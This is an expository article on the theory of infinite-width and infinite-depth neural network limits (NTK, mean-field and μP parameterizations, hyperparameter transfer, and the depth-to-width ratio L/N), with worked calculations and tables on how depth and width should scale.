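# Infinite-width and infinite-depth limits of neural networks, and what they say about how depth and width should scale

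## Width, depth and the question of shape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Most networks consist of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. An engineer can enlarge a network by making its layers wider, so that each handles more numbers at once, or by adding layers to make it deeper. The two changes require different amounts of computation and have different effects on the function the network computes and on how it trains. The question of a network's shape is how to divide a given number of parameters between width and depth.

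Much of the theory on this question comes from letting the width, the depth or both go to infinity and working out how the resulting limit behaves. Only some of the predictions agree with experiments on trained networks.

### A vector that layers add to

Nearly all large networks today are residual networks. Such a network carries a list of N numbers, a vector, from input to output. N is the *residual width*; many papers write "embedding dimension" or simply "width". At each of L layers a *block*, which is a small network with weights of its own, takes the current vector, computes another vector of the same length, and adds it to the one that came in. With h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ for the block's function, the rule is

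h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (1/L^α) · F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ = 1, …, L.

L is the *depth*, and the term that the block adds is its *branch*. The factor 1/L^α scales down every branch according to the depth, and α is the *branch exponent*. At α = 0 the branches are not scaled down, as in most ordinary networks. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares α = 1/2 with α = 1, and much of the theory of deep networks depends on that choice.

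The block has a second width inside it. A simple block multiplies the vector by a matrix to get M numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to N numbers. M is the *hidden width*. Designers usually keep it proportional to N, but they don't have to, and *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) treats it as a separate dimension with its own effect on how a network behaves.

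The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a residual network that works on a sequence. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector of N numbers for each, and runs all these vectors through the same layers in parallel. Each layer has two branches. The attention branch moves information between positions by forming, for each token, weighted averages over the sequence, with weights that depend on the vectors. Several units called heads do this in parallel, and for attention M is the number of heads. The feedforward branch is the two-matrix block just described, applied to each token's vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

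Authors disagree about whether an attention branch and a feedforward branch make one layer or two; here L counts the pair as one. Most designs also normalize the vector (rescale it to a standard size) before passing it to a branch. Some very recent models replace the plain addition with richer ways of combining earlier outputs. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as examples. Most of the theory concerns the plain addition.

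### Counting parameters

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard count. The attention branch has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), each N by N, which makes 4N² parameters. The feedforward branch conventionally has M = 4N, so its two matrices are N by 4N and 4N by N and hold 8N² between them. A layer therefore has 12N², and L layers have

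P ≈ 12N²L.

The formula also holds for many newer transformers, which use three feedforward matrices instead of two but cut the hidden width to 8N/3, so the feedforward parameter count is still 3 × N × 8N/3 = 8N². It leaves out some small terms, as well as the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which can be a large share of the total. These tables add about 2VN parameters for a vocabulary of V tokens. In a 16-layer network of width 1,216 that Wang and colleagues trained, they took up 30% of 407 million parameters. In their 70-layer network of width 640, with nearly the same total, they took up 16%. Comparing shapes at equal size therefore requires deciding whether to count the tables, because at the same total size a narrower network has fewer parameters in its tables and more in its layers.

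The parameter count P is proportional to N²L, so doubling the width N quadruples P, while doubling the depth L only doubles it. A network that becomes four times as deep at constant P must therefore become half as wide.

Kaplan and colleagues trained two networks with about the same number of parameters but very different shapes. One had 48 layers and width 1,600, which gives 12 × 1,600² × 48 ≈ 1.47 billion parameters. The other had 207 layers and width 768, which gives 12 × 768² × 207 ≈ 1.47 billion. Their *aspect ratios* N/L, width divided by depth, were 33 and 3.7. The deeper network revises each token's vector 207 times, with each revision building on the results of earlier ones, but the vector has less than half as many dimensions to hold those results.

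The two networks also differ in how they run. A transformer generating text stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, and this storage grows with the product NL. That product is about 77,000 for the 48-layer network and 159,000 for the 207-layer one. The deeper network also has to run 207 layers in sequence, however many processors are available. But its layers hold 7 million parameters each instead of 31 million, which Dey and colleagues point out suits hardware with little memory, since it can load one layer at a time. These differences don't determine which network predicts text better after training.

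### The vocabulary of training

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network predicts; for a language model it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. *Initialization* is the choice of starting weights, usually independent random draws from a bell curve whose variance the designer picks. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by an amount proportional to the *learning rate*. *Compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, which for transformers is roughly six per parameter per token of training text, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction.

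Learning rate and initial variance are *hyperparameters*, settings that a person chooses before training starts. "The same network, but wider" means little until we specify how these settings change with width. A *parameterization* is a rule that specifies this. The simplest one leaves every setting unchanged as the width N grows, while another might include halving the learning rate of the inner matrices whenever N doubles.

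### What it means to take a limit

Suppose we train networks of width 256, 512, 1,024 and so on, with the same parameterization, dataset and number of training steps. If the output on any given input settles toward a definite value as the width N grows, the function made up of those values is called the infinitely wide network. Nobody builds this network, but the finite ones approach it the way 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 approach 1.

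Scale factors determine whether a limit exists and whether it is interesting. The sum of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one has a typical size of √N, so it grows without bound as N increases. Dividing the sum by √N keeps its size steady, and its distribution tends to a bell curve whatever distribution the original numbers had. Dividing by N instead shrinks it to zero. In a network, each number inside a block is such a sum over N coordinates, and the final vector is a sum over L branches. A parameterization fixes the scale factors, so it also fixes which limit a growing network approaches.

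Nobody can build an infinite network, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) justifies studying one by analogy with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and which describes a real container of gas very well. Following hundreds of billions of individual weights through training is hopeless, but in a suitable limit the random fluctuations average out and a much simpler description remains. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) makes the same comparison and adds the physicist's condition that each such description should come with an explicit range in which it holds.

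This practice rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues propose calling the "Discretization Hypothesis". It holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere, and that enlarging the network mostly reduces the approximation error. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way.

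One can take the width N to infinity first and then the depth L, take L first and then N, or increase both together at a fixed ratio. In some parameterizations, all three give the same limit. In others, the limit depends on the ratio of depth to width, so the network's shape becomes a variable in the theory.

### Three different questions about growth

Discussions of scaling often run together three questions that need separate answers.

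One question is which settings stay best as the network grows. If the best learning rate for a small network is also the best for a large one, an engineer can do all the searching on the small network and use the same rate on the large one. This is called *hyperparameter transfer*, and it saves a lot of money on large models, for which a single training run may be all that anyone can afford.

Another question is how far a finite network is from its limit, measured by the difference between their outputs on the same input. Chizat's main result bounds this difference for residual networks with two-matrix blocks and suitably scaled branches. After a fixed number of training steps, the difference is at most a constant times (1/L + √ρ), where ρ = N/(ML).

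The last is about how fast the loss falls as the network grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law in which the loss of language models is proportional to P^(−0.076), where P is the number of parameters, when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. This law depends only on P, but a theory of shape must describe how the loss depends on width N and depth L separately.

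*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows how a network can do well on either transfer or loss without doing well on the other. For a network of width N, the paper defines the loss gap as the difference between its best loss and the best loss at infinite width. The hyperparameter gap is the difference between the best hyperparameters at the two widths. The transfer gap is how much worse the infinite-width network does with the best hyperparameters for width N than with its own.

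Near its minimum, a smooth curve of loss against learning rate is close to a parabola, so missing the minimum by a small amount b raises the loss roughly in proportion to b². The transfer gap therefore shrinks like the square of the hyperparameter gap. If the loss gap and the hyperparameter gap both shrink like 1/N, the transfer gap shrinks like 1/N². At ten times the width, the loss gap is then ten times smaller and the transfer gap a hundred times smaller, so tuning on a small network is very efficient. But if the hyperparameter gap shrinks only like 1/√N, the transfer gap shrinks like 1/N, no faster than the loss gap. For the same compute, tuning on a small network and copying the result then has no better rate of improvement than tuning at full size. Ghosh and colleagues prove that copying does better exactly when the hyperparameter gap shrinks faster than the square root of the loss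 gap.

In both cases the best settings converge, so convergence alone is a weak property, and it can mislead. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on an artificial task under a parameterization designed for transfer, and the learning rate that was best up to width 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. Longer training adds another difficulty. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that the limiting problem itself changes when the number of training steps grows with width, as it usually does in practice.

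A network can get closer to its infinite limit while its loss gets worse. If two networks give nearly the same outputs, their losses are nearly the same, so a bound on the distance between a finite network and its limit also bounds the difference in their losses. But the limit may itself be a bad network. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, widened image classifiers under one common parameterization and found that the test loss rose as the networks approached their limit. Equal losses also don't show that two networks are close, since the networks can still disagree about individual examples.

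The ratio of depth to width that minimizes a network's distance to a limit may differ from the one that minimizes its loss, and both may be unrelated to keeping the learning rate stable. A claim that "depth should grow in proportion to width" is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose.

### The ratio of 100

According to Dey and colleagues, many designers of language models have kept the width-to-depth ratio N/L near 100 as they scaled up, a practice that goes back to the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes.

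If width is 100 times depth (N = 100L), the parameter count is P ≈ 120,000 L³. A network with 1.47 billion parameters then has about 23 layers and a width of about 2,300, so it is less than half as deep as the 48-layer network above. Increasing P eightfold doubles both depth and width.

If the loss hardly depends on shape, though, the 2020 result gives little reason to prefer a ratio of 100 to one of 50, and even less to hold the ratio constant while networks grow a thousandfold. Dey and colleagues also object that the deeper networks ran with settings unsuited to their depth, which made the comparison unfair. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theoretical results cannot justify a fixed ratio as the best use of compute.

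*Gemstones* (2025), a study of transformers of many shapes, lists earlier work with conflicting conclusions. Levine and colleagues, for example, found that the best depth in large models grows only with the logarithm of the width. If that is right, N/L should rise steadily with size, nearly all new parameters should go into width, and a network that keeps N/L at 100 as it grows will eventually be much too deep.

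## What happens when width goes to infinity and depth stays fixed

The simplest network that can grow infinitely wide has one hidden layer, takes one number x and returns one number:

f(x) = s · Σ v_i φ(u_i x), summed over i = 1, …, N.

Neuron i multiplies the input x by u_i and applies the nonlinear function φ. The result, φ(u_i x), is the neuron's *feature*, what it has extracted from the input, and it contributes to the output with weight v_i. All 2N weights start as independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. There are no residual connections yet, so N is just the number of neurons in a hidden layer. The factor s depends only on N, and the two standard choices, 1/√N and 1/N, lead to very different infinite networks.

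### Random sums and aligned sums

A sum of N random terms with mean zero grows only like √N because most of the terms cancel. If the terms share a nonzero mean, the sum grows like N. For N = 10,000, the two sums are roughly 100 and 10,000. Yang, Hu and colleagues derive nearly all the scaling rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) from this difference.

Before training, v_i has nothing to do with φ(u_i x), so the terms of f are positive as often as negative and their sum has size √N. Training changes this, because gradient descent moves every weight in whichever direction pushes the output toward its target. Suppose the target is y, the loss is half the squared error, and e = y − f(x) is the current error. One step with learning rate η moves u_i by

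Δu_i = η · e · s · v_i φ′(u_i x) x,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. To first order this changes the neuron's contribution to the output by s v_i φ′(u_i x) x · Δu_i = η e s² (v_i φ′(u_i x) x)². The square means that all N contributions have the same sign, so they add up to about η e s² N. For the output to change by an amount of order 1 in one step, η must be proportional to 1/(s²N), and then each u_i moves by roughly η s, which is 1/(sN).

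| At N = 10,000 | s = 1/√N | s = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Learning rate that moves the output by about 1 | about 1 | about 10,000 |
| Resulting change in each feature | about 0.01 | about 1 |

The networks with s = 1/√N and s = 1/N correct their output equally fast. With s = 1/√N and ten thousand neurons, each neuron shifts by a hundredth, and the shifts add up, whereas with s = 1/N every neuron changes substantially. A higher learning rate doesn't make the first network behave like the second, because at a rate of 100 its features would move by about 1 but its output would jump by about 100. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, do this calculation and show that the pattern persists for any number of steps that doesn't grow with N.

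### The untrained network is a Gaussian process

With s = 1/√N, the output of an untrained network is a random sum divided by √N, so by the central limit theorem its distribution tends to a Gaussian (a bell curve) as N grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is the average of φ(ux)φ(ux′) over random u. A random function whose values are jointly Gaussian at every finite set of inputs is called a *Gaussian process*. Neal derived this limit for one hidden layer in 1994.

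Lee and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), worked it out for deep networks. Each layer takes the covariance of the layer below, Σ_ℓ, and turns it into a new one:

Σ_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = average of φ(a)φ(b), where (a, b) is a Gaussian pair with covariance Σ_ℓ.

(Bias terms, if the network has them, add a constant.) We can compute the distribution of an infinitely wide random network by applying this formula L times, without building any network, and then use it for exact Bayesian regression. The deep case needs care because the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian at finite width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews et al., 2018) points out that one argument for the limit takes the layers to infinite width one after another, which gives a weaker result than letting them grow together.

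### Training with a frozen kernel

A training step on one example also changes the output on other inputs. To first order, a step on the example (x, y) raises f(x′) by

η · K(x, x′) · (y − f(x)),

where K(x, x′) multiplies the derivative of f(x) with respect to each weight by the derivative of f(x′) with respect to the same weight, and sums over all weights. This is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. A large K(x, x′) means that whatever the network learns about x carries over strongly to x′. For the one-layer network with s = 1/√N,

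K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ [φ(u_i x) φ(u_i x′) + v_i² φ′(u_i x) φ′(u_i x′) x x′].

This kernel is an average over N neurons, so as N grows it converges to a value that doesn't depend on the random initial weights. During training each weight moves by only about 1/√N, so the average barely changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved both facts in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the initial variance, and it stays constant for any fixed length of training.

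With K constant and squared loss, training becomes a linear problem with an exact solution. Evaluating K on all pairs of training examples gives a matrix. In the limit of small steps, the error along each of its eigenvectors decays like e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue, so a pattern with a ten times larger eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that every eigenvalue is positive for networks with at least two layers and a non-polynomial nonlinearity, when all inputs have the same length. This result matters because the loss is not convex in the weights, so training is not guaranteed in general to reach zero error.

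The drawback of this limit is that training doesn't change the inner products between the feature vectors of different inputs, which for many purposes are what matter. Jacot and colleagues remark that the lower layers still learn, because the tiny changes in their neurons together have a significant effect on the output. People often reuse a trained network by discarding its last layer and fitting a new one to the features for another task. Yang and Hu prove that in the frozen-kernel limit, such pretraining is no better than random initialization, even if one then retrains the whole network on the second task. Present language models depend on pretraining, so this limit can't describe them well.

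Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), showed that when very wide networks don't learn features, the cause is the scale of the model's output more than its width. They coined the term *lazy training* for the case where a model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. They found that almost any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because a small change in the weights is then enough to fit the data.

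Atanasov and colleagues find that if one multiplies the output of a network with s = 1/√N by an extra factor κ, and scales the learning rate by 1/κ² to keep training stable, the features move by about 1/(κ√N). This is 0.01 when κ = 1 and N = 10,000. A network with 100 neurons and κ = 10 is just as lazy, and κ = 1/√N gives feature changes of order 1 at every width.

### The mean-field limit

That last choice amounts to s = 1/N. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen studied this limit for networks with one hidden layer in 2018, as did Chizat and Bach. The output is now a plain average over neurons. To know it, one needs only the distribution of the pairs (u, v). Each neuron affects the others only through the average, which physicists call a *mean field*, and all of them follow the same rule:

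u moves by η e v φ′(ux) x, and v moves by η e φ(ux),

where the raw learning rate is ηN. Yang and Hu derive these equations for ordinary finite steps, whereas the earlier work also let the step size go to zero.

The two limits can be compared by hand when the network has no nonlinearity, so φ(z) = z. Suppose there is one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the learning rate is η = 1/4, and the output starts at zero. The kernel is the average of u² + v², which starts at 2. In the frozen-kernel limit, the first step raises the output by ¼ × 2 × 1 to 0.5, and the second by ¼ × 2 × 0.5 to 0.75. In the mean-field limit, the first step also gives 0.5, but it changes each u to u + v/4 and each v to v + u/4. This raises the average of u² + v² to 2.125, and the second step brings the output to 0.773. The gap is small after two steps, but it arises because training on the data changes the kernel,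 and such changes accumulate over a long training run.

Yang and Hu compared the frozen-kernel and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for every word from raw text. They could compute both infinite-width limits exactly. In the frozen-kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the two groups separated cleanly. The feature-learning limit also beat the frozen kernel and all the finite networks on word analogies, and the finite networks got closer to it as they became wider. The experiment shows a real difference between the limits, but it used linear networks with one hidden layer, so it provides little evidence about deep nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues provide some of that evidence. The image classifiers whose test loss rose with width used the NTK scaling, and the same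 classifiers improved with width once the scaling let them learn features.

An output factor between 1/√N and 1/N does not combine the advantages of both limits. *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023) considers factors s = N^(−1/2−d), for which features move by N^(d−1/2). With N = 10,000, that is 0.1 at d = 1/4, compared with 0.01 at d = 0, but it still goes to zero as N grows, so every d below 1/2 leads to a frozen kernel. Yang and Hu prove a more general version for all rules that set the multipliers, initial variances and learning rates as powers of N. Apart from rules under which training blows up or does nothing, each rule gives either feature learning or a frozen kernel in the limit, never both. The theorem assumes a smooth nonlinearity and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with N. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the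 division to Adam and similar optimizers, for which a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel describes the limit without feature learning.

### Several layers: μP

A network with two or more hidden layers of width N has an N × N weight matrix between each consecutive pair. The matrix's initial entries are random, so each of its outputs is a random sum of N terms, and the entries must have size 1/√N for that sum to be of order 1. Training updates are not random in this way, because the gradient for the weight from neuron j to neuron i is the activation of j times the backpropagated gradient at i. When the network next sees a similar input, the update multiplies each new activation by a similar earlier one, so the N terms mostly share a sign and add up instead of cancelling. The entries of the update must therefore have size 1/N to keep the sum of order 1.

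At width N = 10,000, the initial weights have size 0.01 and the updates have size 0.0001. Each weight changes by about 1%, but the layer's output changes by as much as its own size.

*Maximal update parameterization*, or μP, applies this reasoning to every weight in the network. Yang and Hu require that activations stay of order 1, that the output stays bounded, and that every matrix changes as much as it can without violating the first two conditions. The input weights connect a fixed number d of inputs to N neurons, so their entries and updates can both be of order 1. The output weights multiply N activations that become aligned with them during training, and the products are summed, so their entries and updates must both be of order 1/N.

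In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, the update is the learning rate times the gradient, so the right learning rate is the size of the required update divided by the size of the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Each weight then moves by about the learning rate, so the right rate is the size of the required update.

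| Weights | Initial variance | Required update | Gradient | SGD rate | Adam rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (d to N) | 1/d | 1 | 1/N | ηN | η |
| Hidden (N to N) | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N | η | η/N |
| Output (N to 1) | 1/N² | 1/N | 1 | η/N | η/N |

Biases use the learning rates in the input row. (The appendix of *Tensor Programs V* gives an Adam rate proportional to N for input weights, but this contradicts both the paper's main table and the update size it requires.) Under these rules, doubling the width of a network trained with Adam leaves the input rate unchanged, halves the hidden and output rates, and cuts the initial variance of the output weights to a quarter. For one hidden layer, the rules reproduce the mean-field limit. Yang and Hu prove that no other stable rule in the family they study updates every layer maximally.

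The *standard parameterization*, the usual default in deep-learning software, gives the output weights an initial variance of 1/N and uses one learning rate, independent of N, for all layers. Under SGD, the network's output then diverges after a single step as N grows, unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/N. At that rate, the limit is again a kernel that stays fixed during training. The output layer learns too fast and the input layer too slowly, so no single rate suits both. Networks of ordinary size with default settings still learn features, but those features change less during training as width increases.

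Transformers also need a different attention scaling. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector. Standard transformers divide this product by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is right when the vectors are unrelated. Training aligns queries with keys, so μP divides by the number of coordinates instead.

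### Why the best learning rate should stay put

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the idea behind μP with a toy problem. Suppose we multiply a sum of n random numbers by c and want to choose c so that the result works well in some fixed task. The best c for n = 100 is ten times too large for n = 10,000. But if we write c = k/√n and tune k instead, the problem hardly changes with n, so the best k for a small sum is nearly the best for a large one. The η in the table above corresponds to k. As N grows, the curve of loss against η should approach a limiting curve, and its minimum should approach that curve's minimum.

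The frozen-kernel scaling also has a limiting curve, so this argument alone doesn't single out μP. *Tensor Programs V* argues that μP differs because its limit resembles the finite networks. On Word2Vec, the frozen-kernel limit learns nothing useful at any setting, while finite networks do learn and their settings matter. Other feature-learning rules leave some layer fixed in the limit, so that layer's learning rate has no effect at infinite width, although it has one at every finite width. μP is the only rule under which each layer's learning rate plays the same role at finite and infinite width. This gives good reason to expect transfer but doesn't prove it.

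The team trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard parameterization, but under μP the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. They then tuned a transformer of width 256 with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with width 4,096 and 6.7 billion parameters. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The rerun also used a different method of encoding word positions and lower numerical precision, so the tuned settings may not explain the whole gap.

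*Tensor Programs V* also leaves a puzzle unsolved. The small network has to be wide enough for its best settings to have converged, but if its outputs had converged too, training the large one would be pointless. So the best settings must converge much faster than the outputs do, a condition that Ghosh and colleagues later made precise.

### A proof for linear networks

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves that, for linear networks (products of weight matrices) of any fixed depth, the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as width goes to infinity. The proof covers training on squared loss with full-batch gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, with the first and last layers frozen at their initial values.

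Without a nonlinearity, the output after any number of steps is a polynomial in η, and the proof follows its coefficients as N grows. After one step, the coefficient of η^k shrinks at least as fast as N^(−(k−1)/2). Only the linear term survives, and the loss becomes a parabola in η with an explicit minimum. For a single training example x, Hayou's formula reduces to

best η = d / (L‖x‖²),

where L counts the trained matrices. The best rate at width N differs from this limit by at most a constant times 1/√N. Under the standard parameterization, by contrast, the best one-step rate goes to zero.

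From the second step on, higher powers of η remain and there is no such formula. The proof still shows that the polynomial converges and that its minimum stays away from both zero and infinity. The best learning rate then converges if the limiting loss has a single lowest point, which is a mild assumption. The theorem gives no convergence rate for these later steps, so it doesn't settle whether transfer is fast enough to save compute.

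Hayou also argues informally that the best learning rate grows without bound under the NTK scaling. This is hard to reconcile with the scaling's 1/√N factor, under which a learning rate of order 1 already changes the output by order 1 at any width. In experiments that the theorem doesn't cover, using ReLU networks (whose nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero) of 3, 9 and 27 layers trained with Adam, the best learning rate stabilized as width increased.

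### What a fixed depth leaves open

In Hayou's formula, doubling the depth halves the best one-step learning rate, so a rate that transfers across width can be wrong by a factor of two in a network twice as deep. The μP table doesn't include L. When L is fixed, anything that depends only on depth is a constant that one can absorb into η. That includes the factor 1/L^α on the branches of a residual network, so the infinite-width limit gives no reason to prefer one value of α to another.

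The infinite-width limit also doesn't help divide a parameter budget between depth and width. The infinite-width networks with L = 48 and L = 207 both have infinitely many parameters, so we couldn't use their losses to decide which depth is better for a given parameter count. The limit further assumes that N is far larger than L, which is doubtful for a network with 207 layers and width 768.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, studies a family of scalings for fully connected networks, with a parameter q that runs from 0 (the NTK scaling) to 1 (μP). He finds that the leading effect of feature learning is proportional to L/N^(1−q), where L is depth and N is width. At fixed depth, this effect vanishes as N grows for every q below 1, in agreement with Yang and Hu, but it doesn't vanish if L grows in proportion to N^(1−q). Under the NTK scaling, the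 effect is proportional to L/N, so a network keeps learning features if its depth grows in proportion to its width, even though its kernel would freeze if only the width grew.

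## Depth without residual connections: why the ratio L/N matters

We can calculate exactly the size of the signal that an infinitely wide layer passes on. In a layer of width 100, the random weights make the signal somewhat larger or smaller than that, and the next layer multiplies this error by its own. Residual connections let part of the signal bypass each layer. Without them, every layer replaces the whole vector it receives, so the errors compound in full.

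### Width averages, depth multiplies

Take a linear network without residual connections, in which each layer multiplies a vector of N numbers by an N × N matrix. The entries of the matrices are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance 1/N. Let S_ℓ be the average of the squared coordinates after layer ℓ. Each new coordinate is a sum of N independent Gaussian terms, so for a given previous layer it is Gaussian with variance S_{ℓ−1}. Therefore

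S_ℓ = S_{ℓ−1} · (g_1² + … + g_N²)/N,

where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each g_i² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the factor that multiplies S_{ℓ−1} has mean 1 and variance 2/N, and the mean of its square is 1 + 2/N. The factors in different layers are independent, which gives

mean of S_L² = S_0² · (1 + 2/N)^L ≈ S_0² · exp(2L/N).

Each layer contributes an average over N terms, and the network multiplies L of these averages together. The averages get more accurate as N grows, but their product gets less accurate as L grows. At N = 100, the mean of (S_L/S_0)² is about 1.2 for 10 layers and 7.2 for 100 layers, whereas at infinite width it is exactly 1. Increasing N and L by the same factor doesn't bring the mean closer to 1. At N = L = 10,000, it is 7.4.

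The mean of S_L does not change with depth, but few very deep networks have a signal near the mean. The logarithm of each factor averages about −1/N, so log S_L falls by about L/N on average over L layers. With N = L, half of all random networks have a signal below 0.37 of its starting size, and a few networks with very large signals keep the mean at 1.

Hanin and Nica (2018) prove a general version in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. When L and N are both large, log(S_L/S_0) is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, so S_L is approximately *log-normal*. For linear networks β = 2L/N, and for ReLU networks β = 5L/N. β is larger for ReLU because the nonlinearity sets about half the coordinates to zero. The weights then need initial variance 2/N to keep the average signal constant, and each term in the layer's average becomes 2·max(g,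 0)², which has mean 1 and variance 5. The distribution of the weights hardly matters beyond its variance. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over all layers replaces L/N, so a single layer of width 10 adds as much randomness as ten layers of width 100.

In a ReLU network with L = N, about 95% of random draws give a signal between 0.001 and 7 times its starting size. The same matrix product also gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so gradients vary from draw to draw as widely as signals do. The usual initialization rules fix only the average over draws, but a training run starts from a single draw. The two shapes that Kaplan and colleagues compared have L/N ratios of 0.03 (48 layers) and 0.27 (207 layers). If those transformers had been plain ReLU networks, the mean of (S_L/S_0)² would have been about 1.2 and 3.9, respectively.

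The order of the limits therefore matters. If N goes to infinity first, S_L/S_0 is 1 at every depth. If L goes to infinity first, the signal vanishes in almost every network. If both grow at a fixed ratio, S_L/S_0 stays random however large the network gets, and L/N determines its spread.

### A kernel that is random and moves

At fixed depth, the NTK of an infinitely wide network is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) shows that both properties fail in plain ReLU networks when depth grows along with width.

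For an input x with d coordinates, the mean of K(x, x) over random weights is L(1/2 + ‖x‖²/d), which doesn't depend on N. But the mean of K(x, x)² divided by the squared mean of K(x, x) is exp(5L/N), up to constant factors. So if L/N stays fixed as the network grows, two random initializations still give noticeably different kernels.

Hanin and Nica also calculate how much one step of gradient descent on a single example changes K(x, x), relative to its mean. For inputs whose coordinates have size about 1, their result is of order

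η · (L²/N) · exp(5L/N),

where η is the learning rate. Since the kernel itself grows like L, η must shrink like 1/L to keep the output from jumping. The relative change is then of order L/N when that ratio is small. With 10 layers it falls by a factor of ten whenever the width grows tenfold, but in networks whose depth is a tenth of their width it stays the same.

The theorem covers only the first training step on one example, and only the kernel's value for that example paired with itself. It shows that the kernel moves, but not that this helps the network learn. A large L/N also makes plain ReLU networks numerically unstable to train. Hanin and Nica therefore conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning", where depth and width are both large but L/N is small, so that the network is stable enough to train and still learns some features.

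Corrections of this kind can be accurate even for narrow networks. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) use a bookkeeping method from particle physics to calculate the leading corrections to the kernel's statistics. Their results match randomly sampled networks from a width of about 20. They also find that for ReLU the average of K(x, x) needs no correction at finite width, which agrees with the formula above.

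### An optimal ratio from information theory

If feature learning and random fluctuations both grow with L/N, some intermediate ratio might be best. Roberts and Yaida derive a formula for this ratio in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book based on research with Hanin. They assume that r = L/N is small and expand a network's properties in powers of r, much as physicists start with particles that don't interact and add the interactions as corrections.

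For any one input, the neurons of a layer, before the nonlinearity, are independent Gaussian variables at infinite width but depend on each other at finite width. In the linear example, every neuron in a layer has the same random variance S, so if one neuron is unusually large, S and the other neurons are probably large too. Roberts and Yaida measure this dependence by the covariance between the squares of two neurons, divided by the square of the mean squared value. To leading order it equals νr, where ν is 2 for linear networks, 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh (a smooth S-shaped function). The values for linear and ReLU networks also appear in Hanin and Nica's β.

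Roberts and Yaida then split the k neurons of the output layer into two equal groups and calculate the *mutual information* between them: how much knowing one group's values reveals about the other's, over random draws of the weights. The first two terms are

I = (k²/32)(νr)² − (k²(20 + 3k)/192)(νr)³.

The first term makes I rise with depth and the second eventually makes it fall. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the optimal aspect ratio

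r* = 4 / ((20 + 3k) ν).

With k = 10 outputs, r* is 0.016 for ReLU, so a network of width 1,000 should have 16 layers. For tanh, r* is 0.12, which gives 120 layers at the same width.

The book extends the calculation to residual networks. Let w be the fraction of each new vector's variance that comes from the residual branch; the previous layer's vector supplies the remaining 1 − w. A plain network has w = 1. For a branch with one weight matrix, ν becomes w(4 + w) for ReLU, (2/3)w(2 − w) for tanh and 2w(2 − w) for a linear network. All three shrink as w does, so the optimal depth rises.

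| Best depth at N = 1,000, k = 10 | Plain (w = 1) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 53 | 211 |
| ReLU | 16 | 36 | 195 |
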